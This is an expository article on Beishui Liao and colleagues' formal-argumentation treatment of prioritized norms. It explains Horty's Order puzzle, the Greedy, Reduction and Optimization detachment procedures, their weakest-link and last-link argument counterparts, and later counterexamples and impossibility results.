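# Beishui Liao's work on prioritized norms in formal argumentation

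## Conflicting norms and three ways to derive obligations from them

Prioritized norms are rules of conduct that carry ranks. A statute outranks a by-law, and a colonel's order outranks a captain's. When two rules conflict, the ranks are supposed to determine which one applies. Beishui Liao, a logician at Zhejiang University in China, has worked on how a machine could resolve such conflicts. His main co-authors are Nir Oren of the University of Aberdeen, Leendert van der Torre of the University of Luxembourg and Serena Villata of CNRS, the French national research center. They work in deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

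If two norms contradict each other, the higher-ranked one prevails. But most norms are conditional, and often one applies only because someone has already followed another. In such cases, several sensible procedures produce different obligations from the same ranks. In *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017) took three such procedures from the literature, restated them in a common notation, and matched each with a way of weighing arguments against one another. The paper extends a conference version, *Prioritized Norms and Defaults in Formal Argumentation* (Liao, Oren and colleagues, 2016), and a journal version followed in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* (2019).

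### From ranked laws to graphs of norms

In this literature, the idea of repairing a code of laws by ranking its parts goes back to Alchourrón and Makinson's *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981). They imposed a partial ordering on a code, which may leave some pairs of regulations unranked, and used it to address two faults. The first was ambiguous repeal, which occurs when a legislator wants to remove a rule that also follows from other parts of the code, and several different cuts would remove it. They used the ordering to choose among the cuts. The second fault was contradiction within the code.

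Makinson and van der Torre (2000) introduced a logic for deriving obligations from norms in *Input/Output Logics*. Deontic logicians had usually treated norms as statements that could be true or false, but Makinson and van der Torre (2003) argued in *What is Input/Output Logic?* that people can respect or break a norm and that it makes no sense to call it true. They therefore wrote a norm as a pair (a, x), with a condition a and a result x. The logic takes facts as input and gives obligations as output, and the facts are not in general among the obligations. For example, the fact that it is winter does not make winter obligatory. When the output of a set of norms would conflict with the facts, they cut the set back to its largest subsets that avoid the conflict. There may be several such subsets, and Makinson and van der Torre left open whether to intersect their outputs, merge them or choose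 one.

*Abstract Normative Systems* (Colombo Tosatto, Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2012) represents the pairs as a directed graph. Statements are the nodes, norms are the arrows, and one derives an obligation by following arrows from the known facts. In one example, cottage regulations forbid a fence if there is a cottage but require one if there is a dog. For a cottage with a dog, the arrows lead to both "fence" and "no fence". In some logics, a contradiction like this makes everything obligatory. The paper instead allows a code to have several alternative sets of obligations, each free of contradiction.

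What the graph lacked was any means of preferring one alternative to another. Liao and colleagues put a number on each arrow.

### The Order puzzle

They call the result a hierarchical abstract normative system. It has four parts, written ⟨L, N, C, r⟩:

- L is a finite set of literals, that is, of atomic statements and their negations, plus an element ⊤ that always holds.
- N is a finite set of norms. Each is a pair (a, x) of literals, read "if a holds, x is obligatory".
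- C is the context, the set of facts taken as given. It always contains ⊤ and never contains both a statement and its negation.
- r gives each norm a natural number, its rank. A higher number is stronger.

The definitions below assume a total order, in which no two norms tie. Deriving obligations from the norms and the context is called detachment, and each output of a detachment procedure is an obligation set.

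Their running example is the Order puzzle by the philosopher John Horty, whose *Defaults with priorities* (2007) uses small cases to test ways of applying ranks. Corporal O'Reilly has three superiors. The Captain, who dislikes the cold, orders that in winter the heat should be on. The Major, who wants to save energy, orders that in winter the window should stay shut. The Colonel, who dislikes being too warm, orders that whenever the heat is on, the window should be open.

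Write w for "it is winter", h for "the heat is on", o for "the window is open" and ¬o for its negation. The context is {w, ⊤}, and the norms are:

- the Captain's (w, h), rank 1
- the Major's (w, ¬o), rank 2
- the Colonel's (h, o), rank 3

One arrow leads from w directly to ¬o. Another leads from w to h, and a third from h to o. The step from w to h starts from a fact, but the step from h to o starts from something that is so far only an obligation, since nobody has turned the heat on yet. Deontic logicians still argue about whether such steps are sound, because they look right in some cases and wrong in others. All three procedures below allow them.

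One could also object to the encoding, since the Colonel's order may imply that if the window is shut, the heat should be off. Liao and colleagues deliberately exclude such implied norms and count only those that someone has explicitly issued.

In winter O'Reilly cannot obey all three orders, but any two of them are compatible. Dropping the Colonel's order yields {h, ¬o}, and dropping the Major's yields {h, o}. Dropping the Captain's yields only {¬o}, because no other order requires heat and the Colonel's order does not apply without it. Without ranks, the theory has no way to choose among these three candidates. Each of the three procedures uses the ranks to select a different one, because the strongest order depends on the weakest for its condition.

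### Greedy

Greedy comes from prioritized default logic, which Gerhard Brewka developed from Raymond Reiter's default logic, a logic of rules that apply unless something contradicts them. Greedy starts from the facts and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm that is currently applicable, until none is left. A norm is applicable if its body is in the context or among the conclusions already drawn, and the opposite of its conclusion is in neither.

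On the Order puzzle the steps are these.

1. Only w is available, so the applicable norms are the Captain's (rank 1) and the Major's (rank 2). The Colonel's norm has to wait, because h is not there yet. Greedy applies the Major's norm and adds ¬o.
2. The Captain's norm is now the only applicable one. Greedy applies it and adds h.
3. With h present, the body of the Colonel's norm holds at last. But its conclusion is o, and ¬o is already there. Greedy blocks the norm and stops.

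The obligation set is {h, ¬o}. The Colonel has the highest rank and loses anyway, having arrived too late.

The formula for applicability in the 2017 text contains a misprint. As printed, it rules out a norm only when both the norm's conclusion and the opposite of that conclusion are already present. At step 3 only ¬o is present, so the printed condition would allow (h, o), and the output would contain both o and ¬o. The text's verbal description and worked example use the correct test, as does the formal definition that Liao and colleagues gave in 2016.

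### Reduction

Brewka and Thomas Eiter devised the construction behind Reduction for logic programs, and the 2016 paper still calls it the Brewka-Eiter construction. Their thought was that a conclusion drawn by default is an assumption, and that it should count everywhere when one decides which rules apply, not only for the rules that happen to come later. So Reduction starts from a guess at the final answer and checks whether the guess reproduces itself:

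1. Guess an obligation set X.
2. Collect every norm whose body is in the context or in X.
3. Strip off the bodies, so that (a, x) becomes (⊤, x), which applies unconditionally. Keep the ranks. If two norms have the same conclusion, keep only the higher rank.
4. Run Greedy on the stripped norms. If the output is X again, X is an obligation set of the original system.

For the guess {h, o}, all three bodies are satisfied, so the stripped norms are (⊤, o) with rank 3, (⊤, ¬o) with rank 2 and (⊤, h) with rank 1. Greedy takes o first, which blocks ¬o, and then takes h. The output {h, o} is the same as the guess, so the guess stands.

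Only the guess {h, o} matches what Greedy returns for it. Any guess that contains h makes all three norms available, and Greedy then returns {h, o}. Any guess without h leaves out the Colonel's norm, and Greedy returns {h, ¬o}, which contains h and so cannot match the guess. Greedy's own answer {h, ¬o} fails because once the heat counts as settled, the Colonel's order competes directly with the Major's and outranks it.

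A guess can also support itself circularly. Liao and colleagues give an example that amounts to four norms in the context a: (a, b) with rank 1, (a, ¬b) with rank 2, (b, c) with rank 3 and (c, b) with rank 4. If the guess is {b, c}, every norm is available. The conclusion b then has rank 4, from (c, b), and beats ¬b, so the guess comes back unchanged. If the guess is {¬b}, only the norms that start from a are available. Then ¬b beats b by 2 to 1, and this guess also comes back unchanged. Reduction therefore has two obligation sets here. In the first, b beats ¬b only because of c, which is itself derived from b. Greedy and Optimization, by contrast, always return exactly one obligation set for a totally ordered system, and both return {¬b} on these four norms. For some codes, Reduction finds no guess that comes back unchanged.

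### Optimization

Optimization comes from Jörg Hansen's work on prioritized conditional imperatives. It considers the norms from highest to lowest rank, whether or not their bodies hold yet, and keeps each one that produces no contradiction when combined with the context and the norms already kept. The kept norms form a "maximal obeyable set", and the obligations are whatever can be derived from the context using only those norms.

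1. The Colonel's norm (h, o) comes first. On its own it produces nothing, since h is not reachable from w. There is no contradiction, so Optimization keeps it.
2. The Major's norm (w, ¬o) produces ¬o. Still no contradiction. Optimization keeps it.
3. The Captain's norm (w, h) would produce h, which would set off the Colonel's norm and produce o alongside ¬o. Optimization discards it.

Only {¬o} remains reachable. The Colonel's order adds no obligation to this result, but it is why the Captain's order fails. Greedy cannot produce this result because it selects only norms whose bodies already hold. Optimization selects the strong norm before its body holds, then rejects the weak norm that would have activated it.

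### Which order goes unobeyed

| Procedure | Obligation set | What O'Reilly does | Order left broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | {h, ¬o} | heat on, window shut | the Colonel's (rank 3) |
| Reduction | {h, o} | heat on, window open | the Major's (rank 2) |
| Optimization | {¬o} | window shut, heat stays off | only the Captain's (rank 1) |

In the last row, Optimization removes the obligation to turn the heat on but does not create one to keep it off, because ¬h is not in the set. O'Reilly would still break the Colonel's order by turning the heat on and keeping the window shut.

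Optimization sacrifices the weakest order in the table, but it is disputed whether that makes it the best of the three procedures. Liao and colleagues do not present any of the three as the correct logic. They concede that choosing these three may look arbitrary, given how many logics of ranked norms exist, but defend the choice because the three behave very differently from one another.

The three procedures disagree because a stronger norm, (h, o), applies only once a weaker one, (w, h), has been applied. If the Captain's and Colonel's ranks are swapped, so that (w, h) has rank 3 and (h, o) has rank 1, all three procedures return {h, ¬o}.

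Hansen's own example, which the 2016 paper uses in place of the Order puzzle, has the same structure but concerns a party. An acquaintance says that if you go, you should have a drink (rank 1). Your best friend says that if you go, you should drive (rank 2). Your mother says that if you drink, you should not drive (rank 3). Greedy obliges you to drink and to drive. Reduction obliges you to drink and not to drive. Optimization obliges you to drive, without obliging you to drink. Greedy's answer is harder to dismiss here than in the case of a warm room with a closed window, and Hansen convinced Liao and colleagues that the obligation to drink should not follow.

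### Arguments that defeat one another

All three procedures are nonmonotonic, which means that extra information can remove a conclusion as well as add one. For example, under Greedy, O'Reilly would be obliged to open the window if the Major had given no order, but the Major's order removes that obligation. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung argued that many approaches to nonmonotonic reasoning are forms of argumentation, and gave a theory of argumentation simple enough to test the idea. Liao and colleagues test it for ranked norms, and each of the three procedures has a counterpart in Dung's theory.

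A Dung framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments defeat which. It leaves out what the arguments are about. In the work on norms, an attack is a contradiction between arguments, and a defeat is an attack that still succeeds after priorities are taken into account. A stable extension is one way to define which arguments a reasonable person could accept together. It is a set of arguments that defeats every argument outside it and none inside it.

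Suppose there are three arguments about a window.

- A: open it, because the room is stuffy.
- B: keep it shut, because the forecast is for rain.
- C: that forecast is for tomorrow.

B defeats A, and C defeats B. The only stable extension is {A, C}, because no argument in it defeats another and C defeats B, the only argument outside it. The set {C} is not stable because it does not defeat A, and {B} is not stable because it does not defeat C. A is acceptable even though B defeats it, because C defeats B.

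If B and C instead defeat each other, for example because two forecasts disagree, there are two stable extensions, {A, C} and {B}. If the defeats form a cycle, where C defeats B, B defeats A and A defeats C, there is no stable extension. Any single argument leaves one of the others undefeated, and any two conflict.

Dung also defined more cautious notions based on defense. A set defends an argument if it defeats everything that defeats that argument. A complete extension is a set with no internal defeats that contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and the preferred extensions are the complete extensions that no larger one contains. In the original example, all of these coincide with {A, C}. With the two disagreeing forecasts, the grounded extension is empty, because including either B or C would mean choosing between the forecasts,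 while the preferred extensions are again {A, C} and {B}. In the circle, the grounded extension and the only preferred extension are both empty. A grounded extension always exists, even when a stable one does not, but it may be empty.

Liao and colleagues recast a procedure that already works as argumentation, and the reason they stress in 2017 is explanation. Unlike a list of obligations, a set of arguments shows O'Reilly why the window should stay shut, because it includes the chain of norms that supports each obligation and the argument that defeated each rejected one. They expect that a system built this way could help people understand which norms to comply with, and why. That is plausible, but they had not built the system or tested any explanations on users.

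The 2016 paper emphasizes exchange between agents more. Argumentation is a way for parties with different viewpoints to communicate and resolve their differences, so a logic of norms with an argumentation counterpart is easier to use when several people or programs each have part of the relevant information. The paper acknowledges that the translation helps in applying the logics but does not improve the logics themselves.

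Others had already made the same case for Brewka's prioritised default logic, from which Greedy derives. Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2016), in *Prioritised Default Logic as Argumentation with Partial Order Default Priorities*, recast this logic as an exchange of argument and counter-argument and offered it as a basis for reasoning by dialogue. Their earlier report, *Argumentation Semantics for Prioritised Default Logic* (2015), points to a further benefit. Once a logic has this form, one can establish a conclusion by playing an argument game, in which one side puts forward the conclusion and must answer each counter-argument the other side raises.

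## Turning ranked norms into arguments

Dung's theory starts from a set of arguments and a list of defeats. A code of ranked norms contains neither, so Liao and colleagues construct both from the norms in six steps.

1. List the arguments. Each fact in the context is an argument by itself. So is every chain of norms that starts from a fact, provided that it uses no norm twice and that no two statements along it contradict each other.
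2. Mark the attacks. An argument attacks a chain if its conclusion contradicts any statement that the chain derives, whether at the end or on the way.
3. Lift the ranks from norms to arguments. The code ranks single norms, so one needs a rule for deciding which of two chains is stronger.
4. Keep the attacks that succeed. An attack by a fact always succeeds. An attack by a chain succeeds if the chain is at least as strong as the part of its target that leads up to the contradicted statement.
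5. Find the stable extensions of the resulting graph.
6. Read off the obligations, which are the conclusions of the chains in each stable extension. The bare facts do not count.

In the Order puzzle, step 1 gives four arguments:

- A0: the fact w
- A1: w → h, with rank 1
- A2: w → h → o, with ranks 1 and 3
- A3: w → ¬o, with rank 2

A2 and A3 attack each other because one ends with the window open and the other with it shut. There are no other attacks, and in particular no argument contradicts h. The outcome therefore depends on whether A2 or A3 is stronger.

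### Weakest link and last link

There are two common ways to compare chains. Weakest link compares them by their lowest-ranked norms, here ignoring any norms that both chains share. Last link compares them by the rank of their final norm. If Φ(α) is the set of norms in chain α, the definitions are:

- Weakest link: α is at least as strong as β if some norm in Φ(β) but not in Φ(α) ranks no higher than any norm in Φ(α) but not in Φ(β).
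- Last link: α is at least as strong as β if the final norm of α ranks at least as high as the final norm of β.

Under weakest link, A3 defeats A2, because A2 relies on a norm of rank 1, while the only norm in A3 has rank 2. The stable extension is {A0, A1, A3}, which gives the obligations {h, ¬o}. Under last link, A2 defeats A3, because the last norm in A2 has rank 3 and the last norm in A3 has rank 2. The stable extension is {A0, A1, A2}, which gives the obligations {h, o}. These two sets of obligations match the earlier results of Greedy and Reduction, respectively.

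The clause about shared norms comes from Young, Modgil and Rodrigues (2016), in *Prioritised Default Logic as Rational Argumentation*. They considered a case that amounts to the norms (a, b) with rank 1, (b, c) with rank 2 and (b, ¬c) with rank 3, in the context a. Greedy first derives b and then ¬c, because rank 3 takes priority over rank 2. But the chains for c and ¬c both begin with the norm of rank 1. If the comparison includes that norm, neither chain is weaker than the other, so both attacks succeed and there are two stable extensions. If the comparison ignores it, the chain for ¬c wins because 3 is higher than 2, which agrees with Greedy's result.

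### Why Greedy corresponds to weakest link

Liao and colleagues prove that in any totally ordered system, weakest link yields exactly one stable extension, whose obligations are the ones Greedy derives. Intuitively, a chain's weakest norm determines how long Greedy takes to complete it, which is why the Colonel's order comes too late in the Order puzzle.

To show that there is only one stable extension, they rule out cycles of defeats. Two contradictory chains never contain exactly the same norms. When no norms tie, one norm ranks lowest among those that appear in only one of the two chains, and the chain containing it is weaker. This ordering is transitive, and adding norms to a chain never makes it stronger. Every defeat by a chain therefore runs from a stronger argument to a weaker one, so cycles are impossible. In a finite graph without cycles, one can accept the arguments that nothing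 defeats, reject those they defeat, and repeat until every argument is accepted or rejected.

The last step is to show that the accepted arguments match Greedy's output. Liao and colleagues collect all chains whose steps lie entirely within that output. Suppose a chain outside this collection were undefeated. At the point where it leaves the collection, it would have to be stronger than every accepted chain that contradicts it. Each of those accepted chains would then contain a norm weaker than all the norms found only in the outside chain. But this would mean Greedy had applied the weaker norm while a stronger one from the outside chain was available, which it never does. Every chain outside the collection is therefore defeated.

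### Reduction, last link and cycles of defeat

After Reduction removes the norms' bodies, only a norm's own rank matters, not how the norm came to apply. Similarly, under last link, only the final norm in a chain matters. On this basis, Liao and colleagues prove that the obligation sets of Reduction are the conclusions of the stable extensions under last link.

For the proof, they treat the conclusions of a stable extension as the guess. If a norm applies under this guess but its conclusion is not in it, the stable extension must defeat the chain that ends with this norm, which takes a chain whose final norm ranks higher. Greedy makes the same choice when it runs on the stripped norms, so it returns the guess. To get from a successful guess back to a stable extension, they assume that a chain from the context reaches everything in the guess. Some codes violate this assumption, for example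 when norms support one another in a loop that no fact leads into.

The loop in the earlier four-norm example does have a fact leading into it. From the fact a, the chains are:

- a → ¬b, with rank 2
- a → b, with rank 1
- a → b → c, with ranks 1 and 3
- a → b → c → b, with ranks 1, 3 and 4

The longest chain returns to b. This is allowed because the paper's formal definition of an argument rules out only repeated norms, although the paper describes arguments as acyclic paths.

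Under last link, the longest chain defeats a → ¬b by 4 to 2. But a → ¬b defeats a → b by 2 to 1, and so also defeats the two longer chains that begin with a → b. Since a → ¬b and the longest chain defeat each other, there are two stable extensions. One contains the fact a and the chain a → ¬b, and gives {¬b}. The other contains the fact a and the remaining three chains, and gives {b, c}. The circular support in {b, c} is easy to see in the graph, because the only chain for b that can defeat a → ¬b already passes through b. Under weakest link, this chain cannot defeat a → ¬b, because it contains the norm of rank 1.

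Liao and colleagues also give a six-norm example in which Reduction produces no obligation set at all. The context is {b, p, r}, and the norms form three chains:

- b → c → d, with ranks 0 and 5
- p → ¬d → ¬z, with ranks 4 and 2
- r → z → ¬c, with ranks 1 and 6

Under last link, the chain from b defeats the chain from p, because d has rank 5 and ¬d only rank 4. The chain from p defeats the chain from r, because ¬z has rank 2 and z only rank 1. The chain from r defeats the chain from b, because ¬c has rank 6 and c only rank 0. Each chain is defeated at its first step.

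No stable extension can contain the chain from b. Accepting that chain means rejecting the chain from p, but then nothing defeats the chain from r, which defeats the chain from b. No stable extension can leave it out either, because the chain from p is then accepted and defeats the chain from r, so nothing is left to defeat the chain from b. By comparison, Greedy returns {c, ¬d, ¬z} on these six norms and Optimization returns {¬d, ¬z}. According to Liao and colleagues, one benefit of the translation is that it shows when Reduction reaches no conclusion.

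Both examples depend on the exact comparison in step 4. The formal definition of defeat in the 2017 text compares the attacker with the whole target, not only with the part that leads up to the contradicted statement. The two readings select the same arguments under weakest link, but not under last link. If one compares whole chains in the six-norm example, the chain ending in ¬z still defeats r → z by 2 to 1, but it no longer defeats r → z → ¬c, which ends with rank 6. A stable extension then exists, with the obligations {¬c, ¬d, ¬z}, but it accepts the chain r → z → ¬c while rejecting that chain's first step. In the four-norm example, {¬b} would disappear and only {b, c} would remain.

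The definition is most likely a slip. A proof in the same text compares the attacker with the contradicted part, and the paper's stated results for the two examples follow only from that comparison. Liao and colleagues had also made this comparison in 2016, and Young and colleagues make it explicitly.

With this comparison, an argument that defeats any part of a chain also defeats every longer chain built on that part. Liao and colleagues use this to prove that any complete, grounded, preferred or stable extension containing a chain also contains all its earlier stages. They also prove that an extension's obligations never contradict one another or the context.

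### Extra defeats for Optimization

Optimization can cancel an obligation that no argument contradicts. In the Order puzzle, it cancels the obligation to turn the heat on, although no chain ends in ¬h. Weakest link alone cannot reproduce this result, because no argument attacks A1. Liao and colleagues therefore keep weakest link and add further defeats to the graph.

They define the weakest sub-argument of a chain as the initial part that ends with the chain's lowest-ranked norm. In A2, that norm is the Captain's (w, h), so the weakest sub-argument is A1. Whenever a chain α defeats a chain β under weakest link, every chain that begins with β's weakest sub-argument has to go. There are two ways to bring this about:

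- If α does not begin with β's weakest sub-argument, α defeats every chain that does.
- If α begins with it too, an auxiliary argument called aux defeats all such chains, including α. Nothing defeats aux, and it contributes no obligation.

In the Order puzzle, A3 defeats A2 and does not begin with A1, so it now defeats A1 as well. The only stable extension is {aux, A0, A3}, and the only obligation is ¬o. The argument for turning the heat on fails because doing so would, under the Colonel's order, lead to a conflict with the Major's order.

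The norms (a, b) with rank 1, (b, c) with rank 2 and (b, ¬c) with rank 3 illustrate the purpose of aux. Suppose a clerk has been told to attend a meeting (b). Under one rule, everyone who attends must speak (c), but under a stronger rule, they must stay silent (¬c). Optimization keeps both rules about speaking because neither applies until the clerk has to attend. It then discards the instruction to attend, which would trigger both rules at once, and so nothing is obligatory. Greedy and Reduction would oblige the clerk to attend and stay silent.

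In the graph, a → b → ¬c defeats a → b → c because, ignoring the norm they share, its norm has priority 3 and the other chain's has priority 2. The weakest sub-argument of a → b → c is a → b, which also begins a → b → ¬c. If a → b → ¬c had to defeat every argument that begins with a → b, it would have to defeat itself. Instead, the auxiliary argument aux defeats a → b and both longer chains, which leaves {aux, a} as the stable extension and no obligations.

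Liao and colleagues state that this expanded graph matches Optimization for every totally ordered system. They argue that the additions create no cycle, so there is again only one stable extension. The rest of the proof covers chains containing a norm that Optimization discarded to avoid a contradiction. If one side of the contradiction does not use the discarded norm, that side supplies an accepted argument that defeats the chain. If both sides use it, aux defeats the chain. The claimed match is too general, however, because aux still defeats a shared norm when a stronger chain elsewhere has already settled the conflict.

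### The 2016 version of the result

In the conference paper, Liao and colleagues handled Optimization differently. They added permissive norms, which create exceptions to obligations without creating obligations themselves. Their method, which they called weak contraposition, adds for every norm (a, x) a permissive norm of the same rank that goes from the opposite of x to the opposite of a.

In the party example, your mother's rule (rank 3) yields the permissive norm that if you should drive, you do not have to drink. Your best friend's request that you drive (rank 2) activates this norm. The resulting argument has ranks 2 and 3, so under weakest link it defeats the acquaintance's request that you drink, which has rank 1. You are then obliged to drive but not to drink, as Hansen wanted. Under last link, the same additions produce two stable extensions, one in which you should drink and not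 drive, and one in which your only obligation is to drive.

Liao and colleagues also expressed the idea through what Martin Caminada calls "hang yourself" arguments, in which one adopts an opponent's claim and derives a contradiction from it. For example, if you suppose that you should drink, your mother's rule implies that you should not drive. But your friend's request implies that you should drive, so you have to reject the supposition. They proved that in their setting such an argument defeats the same chains as the corresponding argument by weak contraposition.

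They gave two reasons for replacing this method in 2017. It did not always reject every argument that uses a discarded norm, and the permissive norms made the construction more complicated. A revised Order puzzle in the later paper shows how the old method can fail. It has five norms in the context w:

- (w, h), rank 1: in winter, turn the heat on
- (w, ¬h), rank 0: in winter, keep the heat off
- (w, ¬o), rank 2: in winter, keep the window shut
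- (h, o), rank 3: if the heat is on, open the window
- (¬h, o), rank 4: if the heat is off, open the window

Optimization keeps the three strongest norms and discards both norms about the heat, because either one would require the window to be open. The only obligation is ¬o. The 2017 construction reproduces this result because its added defeats let the chain w → ¬o defeat both w → h and w → ¬h.

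Weak contraposition gives a different and wrong answer, {h, ¬o}. Starting from ¬o, it reverses (h, o) to build an exception to the order to turn the heat on. It also reverses (¬h, o) to build an exception to the order to keep the heat off. These exceptions contradict each other, and the second defeats the first because its final norm is stronger (4 against 3). Nothing is then left to defeat w → h.

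### The earlier result for default logic

Young and colleagues had already proved a counterpart of the Greedy result for Brewka's prioritized default logic, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge the correspondence. Young and colleagues worked in ASPIC+, a general framework for building arguments from premises and rules. Their rules can contain any formula of first-order logic, and an argument can combine the conclusions of several others. In that setting, ignoring shared norms is not enough.

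Their counterexample has five rules, which can be written as norms:

- (⊤, a), rank 1
- (c, d), rank 2
- (⊤, c), rank 3
- (a, b), rank 4
- (a, not both b and d), rank 5

Default logic derives c, then d, then a, and then "not both b and d". Since d already holds, this rules out b. The argument for b uses the rules of rank 1 and 4, while the argument against b must combine two chains, using the rules of rank 1, 2, 3 and 5. Apart from the shared rule of rank 1, the weakest rule in the argument against b has rank 2, so it loses to the argument for b, whose remaining rule has rank 4. Weakest link would therefore accept b, although default logic excludes it.

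Young and colleagues solved this by re-ranking the rules before comparing arguments. In their structure-preference order, the strongest rule that applies at the outset ranks first, the strongest rule that applies after that ranks second, and so on. Here the rule for c ranks first, followed by those for d, a, "not both b and d", and finally b. The argument for b now contains the weakest unshared rule, so it loses. They proved that, under this order and when no two rules tie, the conclusions of the unique stable extension are exactly those of default logic.

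Liao and colleagues do not need this extra ranking, because their arguments are single chains that never merge. Their setting is much less expressive, since a norm can link only one literal to another, but they regard this restriction as an advantage for studying priorities. They suggest that nobody had previously established the matches with weakest link and last link because such questions are harder to study in a framework as general as ASPIC+.

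## Where the translation fails and how to choose a principle

Liao and colleagues proved their results for total orders, in which no two norms tie. In practice ties are hard to avoid. As soon as the Colonel issues a second order, two norms have the same rank. Liao and colleagues show with a small example that Greedy and weakest link can then disagree. The context is a, and the norms are:

- (a, b), rank 1
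- (a, c), rank 1
- (b, ¬c), rank 2
- (c, ¬b), rank 2

Suppose someone is giving a party (a). Two friends ask the host to invite Bob (b) and Carol (c). Under two stronger rules, whoever invites Bob must not invite Carol, and whoever invites Carol must not invite Bob.

Greedy starts with one of the requests, say the request to invite Bob. The rule against inviting Carol now applies and outranks the request to invite her, so Greedy applies it next and returns {b, ¬c}. If Greedy starts with the request to invite Carol, it returns {c, ¬b}.

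Weakest link yields these two obligation sets and a third, {b, c}. The chains a → c and a → b → ¬c each contain a norm of rank 1, so neither is stronger and they defeat each other. The same holds for a → b and a → c → ¬b. The two short chains therefore defeat both long ones, and together with the fact a they form a stable extension. Under {b, c}, the host invites both guests, which breaks both of the stronger rules.

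Last link rules out {b, c} because the long chains end in norms of rank 2 and the short ones in norms of rank 1. But it cannot replace weakest link as the counterpart of Greedy, because last link and Greedy disagree on the Order puzzle.

Greedy has two obligation sets here only if it picks tied norms one at a time. The paper's formal definition, written for total orders, adds all the highest-ranked applicable norms at once. Applied to the party, it would add both invitations in the first step and return only {b, c}. Anyone using Greedy with tied norms therefore has to decide how it handles ties before comparing arguments.

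### Counterexamples without ties

Pardo and Straßer (2024), in *Modular orders on defaults in formal argumentation*, extended the comparison from total orders to modular orders, which allow ties. They also included non-normal defaults, rules whose exceptions can depend on something other than a contradiction of their conclusion. They report finding and addressing problems in the 2016 and 2018 versions of the translation. Their earlier conference paper, *Prioritized Defaults and Formal Argumentation* (2021), had already characterized several systems of prioritized default logic using arguments.

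Some failures are unrelated to ties. The three examples below are not in Liao and colleagues' paper, but readers can check them by hand against its definitions.

As mentioned above, a loop of norms that no fact leads into breaks the match between Reduction and last link. Let the context be a, for "you are invited", with two norms:

- (b, c), rank 1: if you bring a gift, bring a card
- (c, b), rank 2: if you bring a card, bring a gift

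Nothing else requires b or c. But if Reduction starts from the guess {b, c}, both norms apply, their stripped versions are (⊤, c) and (⊤, b), and Greedy returns {b, c}, which confirms the guess. The empty guess is also confirmed, so Reduction gives two obligation sets. But the only stable extension contains just the facts and yields no obligations, because no chain of norms starts from a.

Brewka and Eiter's original construction avoids this problem because it selects among the answer sets of a logic program, and an answer set cannot rest on a loop of this kind. One could fix Liao and colleagues' version by accepting a guess only if a chain from the context reaches each member of the guess.

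The match for Optimization fails when the same discarded norm lies on two different routes. Consider a receptionist on duty (a), with these norms:

- (p, q), rank 1: if you answer the phone, fetch the manager
- (a, s), rank 2: on duty, stay at the desk
- (s, p), rank 3: if you stay at the desk, answer the phone
- (a, p), rank 4: on duty, answer the phone
- (q, ¬s), rank 5: if you fetch the manager, do not stay at the desk

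Optimization keeps the four strongest norms, which produce s and p without contradiction. It discards (p, q), which would produce q and then ¬s. The receptionist should stay at the desk and answer the phone.

In the argument graph, a → s defeats a → p → q → ¬s by 2 to 1. The extra defeats that Liao and colleagues add for Optimization then remove a → p → q as well. But a second chain, a → s → p → q, also leads to q, and nothing removes it. Continuing this chain to ¬s would contradict its earlier step s, so the continued chain is not an argument and never enters a conflict. The stable extension yields {s, p, q}, which means the receptionist should fetch the manager and stay at the desk. That breaks the strongest norm in the code. Greedy returns the same set, so the extra defeats have not changed the outcome.

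Auxiliary arguments can also remove obligations that Optimization keeps. One example has the context a and the norms (a, x) with rank 6, (a, ¬c) with rank 5, (x, c) with rank 4, (b, x) with rank 3, (b, ¬c) with rank 2 and (a, b) with rank 1. Optimization discards only (x, c) and returns {x, ¬c, b}. In the graph, a → b → x → c defeats a → b → ¬c, because their lowest ranks are 3 and 2 respectively when the shared norm (a, b) is ignored. Both chains begin with a → b, so the auxiliary argument aux defeats a → b and the obligation b disappears. This happens even though a → ¬c, whose rank is 5, defeats a → b → x → c.

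On all three codes, Greedy and weakest link still agree. The errors concern the counterparts of Reduction and Optimization.

### Why ties resist a repair

Several later papers returned to the party problem using prioritized default logic, from which Greedy derives. This logic picks tied rules one at a time, so it never returns {b, c}. *Weakest Link in Formal Argumentation* (Chen, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposed a "lookahead" version of weakest link, in which a defeat can also depend on the longer arguments that build on the two in conflict. This version matched default logic on three test cases, including the party problem.

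Pardo, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Weakest link, prioritized default logic and principles in argumentation*, dropped the lookahead version after Christian Straßer pointed out a flaw. An argument could defeat an early stage of a chain without defeating the whole chain. They replaced it with a relation that they read off from the outputs of default logic. One argument defeats another at a given norm if their conclusions contradict each other there and some output of the logic meets two conditions:

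- the logic applied all of the first argument's norms in producing it
- it contains the condition of the norm under attack, or that condition is a fact

In the party example, a → b → ¬c now defeats a → c, because default logic applies both norms in the chain when deriving {b, ¬c}, and a, the condition of (a, c), is a fact. a → c no longer defeats a → b → ¬c, because the only output that contains c is {c, ¬b}, which does not contain b, the condition of (b, ¬c). So {b, c} no longer defeats the long chains and is not stable.

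Pardo and colleagues prove that every output of default logic corresponds to a stable extension under this relation. The converse fails, since one of their examples has eight stable extensions and only seven correspond to outputs of the logic. The relation is also of little use for computing obligations, because drawing the graph requires running the logic first.

Its defeats can also look odd. Suppose there are three unconditional orders: heat on (rank 1), heat off (rank 2) and heat on (rank 3, the strongest). The rank 2 order outranks the rank 1 order but does not defeat it, because default logic never applies the rank 2 order. If someone withdraws the rank 3 order, the rank 2 order then defeats the rank 1 order.

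This dependence on the rest of the code is unavoidable, according to an impossibility theorem in the same paper. It concerns two of the axioms that Dung proposed for defeat relations:

- Attack closure: an argument can defeat another only by contradicting something it derives or by showing that one of its rules does not apply. Every challenge of the latter kind succeeds.
- Context independence: whether one argument defeats another depends only on the two arguments and the ranks of the rules in them.

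Pardo and colleagues prove that no defeat relation can satisfy both axioms and match default logic on every code with ties. Their proof uses the party norms. Without (c, ¬b), default logic allows {b, ¬c} and {b, c}. For {b, c} to be stable, one of its arguments must defeat a → b → ¬c, and by attack closure only a → c can. Without (b, ¬c) but with (c, ¬b) restored, the same reasoning shows that a → b must defeat a → c → ¬b. By context independence, both defeats also hold in the full code. But then {b, c} is stable there too, and default logic does not return it.

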